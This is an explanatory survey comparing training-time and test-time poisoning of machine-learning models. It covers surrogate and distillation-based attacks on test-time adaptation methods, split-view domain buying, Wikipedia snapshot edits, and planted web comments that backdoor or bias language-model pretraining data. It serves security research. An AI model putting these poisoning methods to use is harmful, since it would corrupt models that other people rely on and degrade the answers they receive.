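# How test-time poisoning differs from training-time poisoning: access, update rules, query budgets and partial parameter updates

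## Poisoning before deployment and poisoning during use

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. The attacker plants altered or invented examples among genuine ones, and the model then makes errors that suit the attacker. For a long time, this data was always a training set. Developers gathered it, fitted a model to it, froze the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) and released the result. But some deployed models keep changing their parameters in response to the inputs they receive, so anyone who can submit an input has some influence over the answers other people get.

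Training-time poisoning corrupts a model by inserting or altering examples in the data it learns from before deployment. Test-time poisoning corrupts a deployed model by sending it inputs that it uses to update its own parameters or statistics. Researchers in the field use "test time" to mean any use of a model after training, whether or not it is being tested.

Training-time poisoning is much older than test-time poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms. The test-time literature starts in 2023, when *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) and *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*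 (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) each presented its work as the first of its kind.

### Poisoning a training set

Training is a search for parameters that make a model's loss small, the loss being a number that measures how far the model's answers lie from the correct ones. Developers usually run through the dataset many times (each pass is an epoch) until the loss stops falling. An attacker who can change the dataset but not the search faces a problem inside a problem, which Cong and colleagues write as

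$$\max_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{val};\, \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{A}(D_{train});\, \theta).$$

In the inner problem, on the right, an unsuspecting developer obtains the parameters $\theta^*$ by minimising the loss on $\mathcal{A}(D_{train})$, the training set after the attacker's changes $\mathcal{A}$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses those changes to maximise the trained model's loss on $D_{val}$, data that the attacker has not altered.

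This is difficult because the attacker can judge a change only by its effect on a whole training run, which somebody else will carry out later. Vassilev and colleagues report that a popular shortcut is to craft the poison against a surrogate model held by the attacker and rely on the effect carrying over to the real target. The version of the formula in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also limits how many points the attacker can plant and how much each can be changed.

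*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the labels, the inputs, or both. An attacker would naturally alter only the inputs when someone else assigns the labels, as when the attacker submits a file to a malware-sharing platform and antivirus software labels it. Of the training-time attacks, this is the most similar to test-time poisoning, in which the attacker supplies inputs but never labels.

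The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which lowers overall accuracy. An early attack on spam filters planted training emails that were labelled as spam but full of words from legitimate mail, which led the filter to block legitimate mail. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on a few chosen inputs or one class of input, and can leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a particular trigger. BadNets (2017) added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier put any image with the patch into that class.

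Unlike poisoning, the better-known adversarial example leaves the model's parameters $\theta$ unchanged. The attacker takes an input $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for an altered version $x'$, within some small distance of $x$, that gives a high loss $\mathcal{L}(x', y; \theta)$. The model misclassifies the attacker's image, but its predictions for other users stay the same. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, saying that ordinary adversarial attacks degrade predictions on the attacker's own input, while test-time poisoning degrades predictions on inputs that other users submit. The techniques still overlap. Cong and colleagues build most of their poisons with a standard generator of adversarial examples, so the same altered image could cause a single error in a frozen model and make an adapting model less accurate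 for every user.

### Why a deployed model updates itself

A model that does well on data resembling its training set can do badly on other data. Cong and colleagues measured this on ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With its parameters frozen, the network classified 93.00% of clean test images correctly. Even without an attacker, its accuracy fell to 58.10% on images with simulated glass blur at the highest of five severities, 64.80% on images with fog, and 19.20% on images with changed contrast, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

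Developers can prepare for some of this by training on more varied images. But Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, point out that training-time remedies cannot anticipate every future condition and often need original data and labels that are unavailable after deployment. Test-time adaptation (TTA) instead updates the deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, assuming, for example, that a stream of foggy images contains usable information about fog.

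Test-time adaptation often improves accuracy. Two of the methods that Cong and colleagues tried, TENT and RPL, raised the same ResNet-18's accuracy under fog from 64.80% to above 80% after ten batches of foggy images. A third, DUA, reached 76.50% after only ten single images. These conditions were favorable because the images used for adapting all had the same corruption as the images used for scoring. The gain is less certain in less controlled conditions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and reports the range of outcomes named in its title.

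### The loop of input, update and prediction

Nguyen and Nguyen describe the common core of these methods compactly. Let $\theta_t$ be the model's parameters at step $t$ and $X_t$ the inputs that arrive at that step. The service first applies its update rule $U$, the formula by which incoming inputs change the model, to get

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, X_t),$$

then answers $X_t$ with the updated model, and then waits for $X_{t+1}$. Some methods vary the order a little; TENT saves computation by letting part of each update take effect only from the next batch. Methods also differ in what they keep. Under persistent adaptation every update stays in place for later inputs. Under episodic adaptation the service discards the update after each answer and starts again from the original parameters, so whatever damage an input does ends with that answer.

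$X_t$ may be a single input, as it is for DUA and for a method called test-time training (TTT). More often it is a batch, a group of inputs that the service processes together and that may come from different users. Cong and colleagues used batches of 200 images for TENT and RPL. Batches matter for security because of a component found in many image networks, the batch normalisation layer. Such a layer rescales each internal value $z$ to

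$$\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} \cdot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, the affine parameters. A conventional model uses a mean and variance left over from training. Many adaptation methods recompute them from the test batch, and from that moment each input's result depends on its neighbours.

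A small example shows how much one user's image can affect another's. Suppose four users' images produce the values 1, 2, 3 and 2 at one point in the network. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the third image's normalized value, before scale and shift, is about +1.4. If the fourth image produces 10 instead of 2, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to about 3.5, and the third image's normalized value falls to about −0.3, even though the image itself hasn't changed. Wu and colleagues' attack exploits this dependence.

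Recomputing a mean and variance requires no right answer, but updating weights does. No one supplies labels at test time, so methods use a substitute. Some treat the model's own prediction as correct, and this prediction is called a pseudo-label. TENT instead makes the model more confident by lowering the prediction entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are. TTT trains the model on a side task with a known answer, which is to recognise how far the service has rotated an image. With pseudo-labels and TENT, the model trains on its own confident mistakes, whether or not there is an attacker.

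### Where test-time poisoning fits

An attacker who can get inputs into this loop faces a two-level problem again. Wu and colleagues write theirs in that form, and for an untargeted attack it reduces to

$$\max_{X_{mal}} \; \mathcal{L}(X_{ben};\, \theta_{t+1}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t,\; X_{ben} \cup X_{mal}).$$

The attacker chooses the malicious inputs $X_{mal}$ so that, after the update, the model does badly on the benign inputs $X_{ben}$, which are unaltered inputs from ordinary users. The inner problem is one update on unlabelled inputs, usually a single step, instead of a long minimisation over a labelled dataset.

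Test-time poisoning can have all the same aims as training-time poisoning. Cong and colleagues' attack is untargeted, and Wu and colleagues also force chosen labels onto chosen images. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack is close to a backdoor, since it sends only inputs with their trigger to the wrong class and keeps other predictions close to normal. Their attacker has no access to the training data, although Vassilev and colleagues had written a year earlier that backdoor attacks require control of both training and testing data.

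That mismatch reflects how the NIST taxonomy divides the subject. For predictive models such as classifiers, it places poisoning in the training stage, and evasion (attacks with adversarial examples) and privacy attacks in the deployment stage, when "the ML model is already trained". It also lists query access, the ability to send inputs and receive predictions, among the capabilities an attacker might have. The uses it gives for this access are evasion, privacy attacks and attempts to increase a system's computing load. It does not include poisoning, although sending queries is the only contact Cong and colleagues allow their attacker.

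The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues collect fit poorly into a division between poisoning before deployment and poisoning during use. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of hostile conversation on Twitter. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and others fed variants of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the family. Each of these systems was already in public use and still learning from what it received, and Vassilev and colleagues conclude that online learning carries its own risks. It is therefore more useful to classify attacks by whether the model learns from the input than by whether it has been released.

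Here, "test-time poisoning" has the same meaning as in *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), where malicious inputs arrive during deployment and steer the model's adaptation. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models that write out their reasoning, uses the term for a different attack, in which planted prompts, worked examples or system instructions steer a model "without modifying model weights". Once the planted text is removed, the model behaves as it did before.

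### Five differences and three verdicts

Cong and colleagues list five ways in which the test-time attacker's situation departs from the training-time attacker's.

1. A training-time attacker needs to be able to modify the training set. A test-time attacker does not poison that set and has no control over the training.
2. A model in training meets each poisoned sample over several epochs, which makes the sample more memorable. An adapting model usually makes a single pass over each arrival.
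3. Poisoned and benign inputs travel through one pipeline while the model keeps changing, so ordinary users' inputs affect how well the poison works.
4. The attacker has a query budget, a number of inputs beyond which the attack would lose its stealth.
5. Adaptation methods usually update only part of the model, to keep it from forgetting its original task. Training-time poison acts on all the parameters.

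In their introduction, before presenting any experiments, they infer from these differences that test-time attacks are "harder to succeed" than training-time ones. Their results are in slight tension with this claim, since ten poisoned samples were enough to cut one model's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues, writing in the same year, lean toward the opposite view. They say their attack is "easier to deploy in real-world environments" than poisoning a training set because it assumes access only to unlabelled test data. Vassilev and colleagues give them some support, noting that conventional poisoning is difficult to mount in practice because it requires control over the training process. But they add that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks for models built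 on public data. The attacker Wu and colleagues model also has more access than an ordinary user. This attacker knows the model's current parameters and can read the benign inputs in the batch, and they suggest it could be a malicious insider. Sending inputs is easy, but the attacker needs this inside knowledge to work out which ones to send.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a test-time attack could well be both easier to deploy and harder to succeed with. "Easier to deploy" is mostly about getting into a position to attack, and "harder to succeed" is mostly about how much damage an attacker can do from there.

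Su and colleagues raise a different objection, that the early studies overstated the danger. They argue that a real attacker would not see other users' inputs or the live parameters of a model that changes with every batch. They would also count any query spent preparing the attack against the budget. Nor, they argue, could the attacker take over the whole stream, or inject all the poison before adaptation starts, as they say happens in the experiments of Cong and colleagues. (The threat model in that paper is stricter than this suggests, since the attacker cannot control the order in which poisoned samples arrive, and the model may already have adapted to an unknown number of other inputs.) When Su and colleagues tested existing attacks under their own conditions, they found adaptation methods "more robust than previously believed".

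This claim concerns the size of the risk and does not rank test-time against training-time poisoning. It also leaves considerable risk. Su and colleagues designed their own attack for the stricter conditions, and it outperformed the earlier ones. Nguyen and Nguyen report success on around 90% of the inputs that carry their trigger, with an attacker who knows the model's initial public parameters but neither the update rule nor anyone else's inputs.

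Cong and colleagues disagree directly with Wu and colleagues about the first item on the list. Both consider an attacker who never touches the training set, but Cong and colleagues count this as a handicap, while Wu and colleagues count it as the attack's main convenience.

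## What the attacker can see and change

A test-time attacker never touches the training set, which can be a handicap or a convenience, depending partly on how hard that set is to reach. If a firm trains on its own private records, outsiders have almost no way to tamper with them. But many large models learn from text and images that developers collect from the public web, where an attacker can sometimes plant data very cheaply.

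### The cost of reaching a training set

Maintainers of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each developer then downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names will have expired since the maintainers compiled the list, and whoever buys one decides what later downloads from it contain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) named this split-view poisoning and estimated its cost in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of it, or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller set of face photographs.

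Even 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images, and Carlini and colleagues needed only 1,000. They replaced that many in a private copy of the dataset and used it to train a model that matches pictures to text. They had no control over the captions, so they chose to replace images whose captions already suited their purpose. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted 60% of the time. In a second experiment, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

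An attacker can also poison training data by editing a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Developers train on these periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and the snapshot process reaches each article at a predictable time. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when the article is copied stays in the snapshot permanently.

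Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found none. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and six of those datasets now include the recommended checks that a downloaded image is the original. Three datasets released after the warning still lacked such checks.

Text collections that developers build by crawling the whole web are harder to target, because the attacker doesn't know which pages will end up in them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could get in by commenting on other people's pages. They estimated the chance of success in three stages, working on copies of pages and leaving live sites alone. Of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers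 swapped planted comments for the real ones, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of the pages that were left, 5.5% passed the filters that developers use to remove junk and text in other languages. Multiplying the three gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13% of pages. That is roughly twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. The same method ruled out online adverts as a route, since their text doesn't appear in what the crawler saves.

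The number of successes an attacker needs is less clear. Graf and colleagues assume 250 poisoned documents, a figure from an experiment by Souly and colleagues on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016% of the largest training run. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as the models grew. Assuming 250 documents are needed, Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they think automated commenting could manage.

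I would treat this as a rough guide at best.

Souly and colleagues' documents averaged nearly 1,700 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 poisoned pages may do much less than 250 poisoned documents. The backdoor in the original experiment only made the model produce gibberish. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes that kind of poison, but about two-thirds of planted factual claims survive.

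Later training can weaken the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues trained language models on data with planted preferences, for example for one carmaker over another, and the models came to favour the attacker's choice. Training the models to follow instructions, as developers usually do next, weakened this effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept under 15%.

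For models trained on the open web, needing access to the training data is less of an obstacle than Cong and colleagues' list suggests. The larger difficulty is that an attacker who plants a comment or buys a domain usually can't tell which model, if any, will learn from it, and may wait months for an effect.

### What the input channel hides

A test-time attacker can send input directly to the model, without waiting for a crawler to find it. A model that adapts to everything it receives will learn from that input almost at once. The hard part is choosing what to send without seeing the model's current parameters or the rest of the batch.

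A common way to attack a frozen model with hidden parameters is to send it many slightly different versions of one image and learn from its answers which changes help. Su and colleagues point out that this stops working under test-time adaptation, because every query changes the model the attacker is trying to measure.

Some published attacks assume that the attacker can see the model's parameters and inputs. Wu and colleagues assume this, as do Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, but the latter object that even a malicious insider would not know the correct labels of other users' inputs. At the other extreme, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, describe an attacker who sees only the labels the model predicts for the attacker's own images. The table is ordered roughly from the most access to the least.

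| Attack | Model parameters | Other users' inputs | Model's outputs | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current | Visible | Can compute them | Correct labels of other users' inputs, for untargeted attacks |
| Rifat and colleagues | Current | Visible | Can compute them | Knowledge of the adaptation method |
| *FedPoisonTTP* | Shared model, as broadcast each round | Hidden | Can compute them for the shared model | A place among the participants |
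| Su and colleagues | Initial only | Hidden | Class probabilities for own queries | Labelled images of their own |
| Cong and colleagues | None | Hidden | None | Knowledge of the adaptation method; data similar to the training set |
| Hoang and colleagues | None | Hidden | Predicted labels for own queries | Labelled images; a long run of the input stream |

The last two rows could go in either order, since Cong and colleagues' attacker needs no outputs and Hoang and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to know the adaptation method. The usual labels don't help much because papers label the same attack differently. Hoang and colleagues class Cong and colleagues' attack as white-box, Su and colleagues call it grey-box, and Rifat and colleagues call it black-box. Black-box best fits the threat model that Cong and colleagues state, so it is hard to accept Hoang and colleagues' description of their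 own attack as the first black-box one.

Rifat and colleagues' objection about labels turns out to matter a great deal. They tested it with TENT on CIFAR10-C, a benchmark of CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of simulated corruption, and altered 40 images in each batch of 200. Without an attack, the model misclassified 19.72% of the images. Wu and colleagues' untargeted attack raised this to 33.62% when the attacker knew the correct labels, but only to 20.67% when the attacker had to use the model's own predictions instead. (The targeted version needs only the wrong label that the attacker wants, so the objection doesn't apply to it.)

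Rifat and colleagues then designed an attack that needs no labels. In the features that the network computes just before its final answer, images of one class normally form a tight cluster, and an image far from the centre of its cluster is more likely to get the wrong label. The attacker therefore chooses poisons so that the resulting update will scatter the features of other users' images. This attack raised the error to 37.95%, higher than the older attack reached with correct labels.

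### Training a stand-in for the hidden model

An attacker without the target's current parameters can work on a surrogate model. Cong and colleagues build theirs without using the target model. They collect images similar to the target's training data, such as ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and train a separate classifier on them. For attacks on TENT and RPL, the surrogate is a VGG-11, a different type of network from the ResNets they attack.

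Next they alter a clean image, within a fixed limit per pixel, to worsen the surrogate's behaviour in a way that matters to the adaptation method. They maximise the surrogate's prediction entropy against TENT and RPL, and its error on the rotation task against TTT. They resize the image at random while altering it, so that the result depends less on quirks of the surrogate. Finally they submit the altered images and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that misleads one network to mislead others trained on similar tasks.

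Two details suggest that the attacker had a somewhat easier task in these experiments than under the threat model. In the TTT experiments, which produced the paper's most striking result, the surrogate was a two-branch ResNet like the targets, although the threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture. Cong and colleagues report that the surrogate's training images did not overlap with the target's, but Su and colleagues, citing the released code, say that both models were trained on the same CIFAR-10 training set.

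One of the four attacks, the one against DUA, needs no surrogate model. DUA updates only its normalisation statistics and has no loss function for an attacker to target, so Cong and colleagues just add random noise to an image. They note that this makes the attack easier and means it needs fewer resources.

### Keeping the stand-in up to date

A surrogate that never changes gets further from the target as the target adapts. Su and colleagues deal with this by updating the surrogate as well. Their attacker starts from the model's initial weights, which are public for many popular models, and then repeats a short cycle:

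1. The attacker submits a batch of poisoned images, $B_a$, and the service returns the probability it gives to each class.
2. The attacker adjusts the surrogate until its probabilities for those images are close to the ones the service returned.
3. The attacker uses the adjusted surrogate to prepare the next batch.

The second step is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. It minimises

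$$\frac{1}{|B_a|}\sum_{x \in B_a} \frac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\hat\theta_t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\hat\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\theta_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $h(x;\theta_t)$ is the target's set of probabilities for image $x$, $h(x;\hat\theta_t)$ is the surrogate's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The divergence depends on which set comes first, so the formula averages both directions. The poisoned images do double duty, corrupting the target and reporting on its current state, so the attacker spends no extra queries on keeping up.

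The attacker still can't see other users' inputs. Su and colleagues instead use a set of the attacker's own clean images, which they assume resemble what other users send. They add a penalty, called feature regularisation, that grows as the network's internal features for the poisoned images diverge from those for the clean ones. Keeping the features similar is meant to make damage done through the poisoned images carry over to the clean ones.

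### How much hidden parameters protect

To measure how much the surrogate helped, Su and colleagues prepared poisons on the initial model, the surrogate, and the live target, which a real attacker would not have. They tried two objectives. The balanced low-entropy objective pushes the model towards a confident wrong prediction on each poisoned image, and varies the wrong class from image to image. The high-entropy objective spreads the probability for each image across the wrong classes. The table gives the error on other users' images for TENT on CIFAR10-C, where the error without an attack was 19.72%.

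| Objective | Initial model | Surrogate | Live model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced low-entropy | 19.26% | 20.22% | 25.14% |
| Balanced low-entropy, with feature regularisation | 38.09% | 54.07% | 56.75% |
| High-entropy | 63.00% | 72.77% | 72.01% |
| High-entropy, with feature regularisation | 37.27% | 73.86% | 73.62% |

In the second row, attacks using the surrogate caused about 93% as much extra error as attacks using the live model. With the high-entropy objective, they caused at least as much. Hiding the current parameters therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who had the initial weights and could see class probabilities.

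The first row shows that access to the current parameters may not be the main thing an attacker lacks. The low-entropy attack added only about five points of error when the attacker had the live model but didn't use feature regularisation, and more than 18 when the attacker used feature regularisation with only the initial model. In this case, making the malicious inputs resemble other users' inputs helped more than knowing the current parameters.

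If the service returned no outputs, the attacker would have only the initial model to work with. That would do little to protect TENT, since the high-entropy attack still reached 63.00% error. It would help more with EATA, an adaptation method that ignores inputs the model is very unsure about. EATA's error without an attack was 18.03%. The low-entropy attack with feature regularisation raised it to 23.28% using the initial model, 45.20% using the surrogate and 52.32% using the live model. So if a service already filters its inputs, withholding class probabilities could protect it much better than keeping the weights secret.

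Rifat and colleagues ran a similar check on their own attack. When they gave the attacker the initial parameters instead of the current ones, the error for TENT fell only from 37.95% to 35.98%. Some of that drop may not come from out-of-date weights, because a similar drop appeared for TeBN, which recomputes normalisation statistics for each batch but does not update the weights.

Both experiments assume that the initial weights are public, so they provide little evidence about attacks on a model whose weights a company has never released. An attacker would then have to build a surrogate from scratch, as Cong and colleagues did.

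### When participants share their updates

Some systems give every participant a copy of the model. In federated learning, each participant (a phone or a hospital, for example) trains on its own data and sends only the resulting change in parameters to a central server, which averages the changes and broadcasts a new shared model. *FedPoisonTTP* considers the case where participants also adapt to unlabelled inputs during use. If participant $i$ sends the change $\Delta\theta_i^t$ in round $t$, the server computes

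$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \sum_i w_i\, \Delta\theta_i^t,$$

where $w_i$ is the participant's share of the data in that round and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

A malicious participant sees each broadcast model $\theta^t$ but not the other participants' data or changes, so it has to guess the next shared model. It averages the recent changes in the broadcast model, subtracts an estimate of its own contribution, and treats the remainder as the others' probable next change. It then adds the change it plans to send, which gives a surrogate for $\theta^{t+1}$ on which it can test poisoned inputs. When the real model arrives, the attacker corrects the surrogate by matching its outputs to the real model's, much as in Su and colleagues' method. The attacker can also change more than an ordinary user because it runs its own training and sends parameters back, though it keeps each change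 small enough to look normal.

In the main experiments, five of the ten participants were malicious and poisoned half of each of their batches, a much stronger attack than the formal threat model's single malicious participant. With TENT on the 100-class benchmark CIFAR-100-C, honest participants' accuracy fell from 68.13% to 55.15% when the server averaged everyone's changes. When participants adapted separately and shared nothing, it fell only from 68.59% to 67.18%. On CIFAR-10-C, the drop with sharing was much smaller, from 81.19% to 77.95%.

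These figures probably include some error that the attack did not cause. With another adaptation method, CoTTA, honest participants lost 4.5 points on CIFAR-100-C even when nobody shared anything, so no poison could have reached them, possibly because the five honest participants had harder data than the group as a whole.

Secrecy again made little difference. With the high-entropy objective and feature regularisation, honest participants' accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 54.58% when the attacker had full access and 55.15% when it used the surrogate. This is less surprising than Su and colleagues' result, because the attacker receives the real shared model in every round it joins and only has to guess one step ahead.

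### Attacking with the model's own mistakes

Hoang and colleagues' attack, Reusing of Incorrect Predictions, uses no surrogate model and alters no images. The attacker picks a class, submits labelled images of it, and notes which ones the model gets wrong. In later rounds, the attacker resubmits those images along with any newly misclassified ones. Each time the model trains on its wrong predictions, it becomes more confident in them.

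To work well, the attack needs randomly altered copies of the inputs as well as repetition. Many adaptation methods train on such copies, for example flipped or recoloured versions, because this usually improves accuracy. When the model's answer for the original input is wrong, training on the copies spreads the mistake to similar images and moves the boundary between classes into the attacked class's region. Eventually the model may stop predicting that class at all. In Hoang and colleagues' tests, stronger alterations made the model more vulnerable, and a method that trained on no altered copies resisted the attack well.

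The damage varied a lot. Over 500 rounds of 64 images, the average error per class on CIFAR-10-C rose from 33.85% to 47.04% for the PeTTA method, but only from 31.05% to 34.17% for CoTTA. On CIFAR-100-C, the TRIBE method's error rose from 36.08% to 56.91%. On ImageNet-C, a harder benchmark with 1,000 classes, EATA's error barely changed.

Hoang and colleagues' attacker knows little, and compensates by sending 500 rounds of 64 images, or 32,000 submissions. They acknowledge that the attack has to occupy the input stream for a long time, and Su and colleagues consider that kind of control unrealistic. However, a filter that searches for altered pixels would not flag the individual images, and an ordinary user could produce the same pattern by accident by resubmitting pictures that the model keeps getting wrong.

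## How a single pass of unlabelled updates carries a poison

Hoang and colleagues' attacker resubmits the same images for hundreds of rounds because an adapting model usually learns from each submission only once. In conventional training, the developer repeats the data, so one planted example can influence the model in every epoch. Cong and colleagues count this difference among the reasons why test-time attacks should be harder. An adapting model also updates without correct labels, which matters more than the lack of repetition.

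### One step and no label

Most training works by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and the training software moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers it. Over $E$ epochs, each example contributes to $E$ of these steps. An adapting service that uses gradients takes, in the simplest case, one step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_t;\, \theta_t),$$

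where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step and $\ell$ is the method's own objective. It then moves on to the next input or batch.

Repeating the data over many epochs gives a training-time attacker limited help. If poison makes up 1% of a dataset, ten epochs give ten times as many steps on both the poison and the clean data. Extra epochs help mainly by giving the model time to fit unusual examples that conflict with the rest. A test-time attacker can get some of the same effect by sending more inputs, but this takes a larger query budget.

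The formula also contains no label $y$. A training-time attacker who controls labels can pair a picture of a dog with the label "ship", and training will push the model towards that answer. A test-time attacker chooses only the picture, and the method's objective determines what the model learns from it. The attacker therefore has to find pictures that make this objective do harm, and what counts as a harmful picture depends on the update rule.

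### Learning from rotated images

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, built TTT around a network with two branches that share their early layers. One branch names the object in a picture. The other says whether someone has turned the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Developers train both branches together. After deployment, the service rotates each incoming image itself, so it knows the right angle without asking anyone, and updates the shared layers $e$ by

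$$e_t = e_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla_e\, \ell_s(x_t;\, e_{t-1}, \pi_s).$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the rotation branch and $\ell_s$ is its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the branch gives to the correct rotation angle. Cong and colleagues update the rotation branch as well, and leave the object branch fixed. Sun and colleagues' episodic version takes ten steps on each image, while the persistent version, which Cong and colleagues attack, takes one.

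It isn't obvious why practice at judging angles should help a network name objects. Sun and colleagues proved that, for smooth and convex losses, a small enough step on the rotation loss also lowers the object loss on the same image whenever the two gradients are sufficiently aligned:

$$\langle \nabla \ell_m(x, y; \theta),\, \nabla \ell_s(x; \theta) \rangle > \epsilon.$$

Real networks are not convex, but the result still described them well. Across 75 test sets of corrupted images, the correlation between this product and the improvement in accuracy was 0.93 for the episodic version and 0.89 for the persistent one.

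Sun and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a toy network, and a short extension of their example shows how one person's input changes another person's answer. The network multiplies an input $x$ by a shared matrix $A$, then predicts $v^\top A x$ for the main task and $w^\top A x$ for the side task, whose target is $y_s$. With a squared-error loss, one side-task step on the attacker's input $x$ changes the main prediction for another user's input $u$ by

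$$\eta\,(y_s - w^\top A x)\,(v^\top w)\,(x^\top u).$$

The change is proportional to the model's side-task error on the attacker's input, to the overlap $v^\top w$ between the two tasks, and to the similarity $x^\top u$ between the two inputs. In this example, the side task helps only if the overlap is positive, so a service can't remove the overlap to block the attacker without also losing the benefit of TTT. The similarity term fits Su and colleagues' finding that poisons did more damage when their features resembled those of clean images.

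Cong and colleagues' poison raises the side-task error at all four angles, working through them in turn and repeating the cycle three times. On the target model, losses clustered around 1.5 for poisoned images and were roughly zero for benign ones. A model that gave equal probability to all four angles would have a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the poison made the rotation branch slightly worse than guessing.

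This helps explain why a single update per input can be enough. When the loss on a benign image is close to zero, its gradient is usually tiny too, so the image barely changes the model. A poisoned image with a large loss can change it much more.

The angle labels are still correct for a poisoned image because the service rotated it. The harm comes from how the shared layers must change to recover the angle despite the altered pixels. Cong and colleagues expect these changes to erase information learned in training, and cite earlier work that found a strong link between accuracy on rotations and accuracy on objects. In one of their tests, 50 poisoned images reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy under glass blur to 30.87%, compared with 61.90% with frozen parameters.

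Benign images can also be poor training data. When Sun and colleagues tested TTT on video frames, accuracy on aeroplanes did not improve. Many frames had black margins that revealed the rotation angle, and even a person often can't tell which way up a picture of a plane in the sky should be.

### Running averages

Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, designed DUA (dynamic unsupervised adaptation) to adjust a model without computing gradients. For the $k$-th input since deployment, the service updates the running mean and variance in each batch normalisation layer by setting

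$$\hat\mu_k = (1-\alpha_k)\,\hat\mu_{k-1} + \alpha_k\,\mu_k, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_k = (1-\alpha_k)\,\hat\sigma^2_{k-1} + \alpha_k\,\sigma^2_k,$$

$$\alpha_k = 0.1 \times 0.94^k + 0.005.$$

The service expands the new image into a batch of randomly flipped, cropped and rotated copies, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma^2_k$ are the mean and variance that this batch produces at that layer. The weight $\alpha_k$, which Mirza and colleagues call momentum, starts at about 0.1 and falls towards 0.005. They chose a falling weight because a fixed one made adaptation either unstable or slow. Large steps help early on, when the statistics are still far from those that suit the new conditions.

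These large early steps work well on benign images. In Mirza and colleagues' tests on the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions, five images reduced a ResNet-26's average error from 49.2% to 36.4%, and 25 images reduced it to 28.3%.

The random noise that Cong and colleagues add to an image when attacking DUA widens the gap between the image's statistics and those of ordinary images, and the update rule cannot distinguish this noise from a natural change such as different weather. Suppose the variance at some point in the network is 1 for ordinary images and 4 for poisoned ones, and poisoned images supply 55% of the running variance, which is then about 2.7. If the mean has not moved, a value that used to be normalized to 1 is now normalized to 0.61. The later layers therefore receive smaller values than they were trained on, although their weights have not changed.

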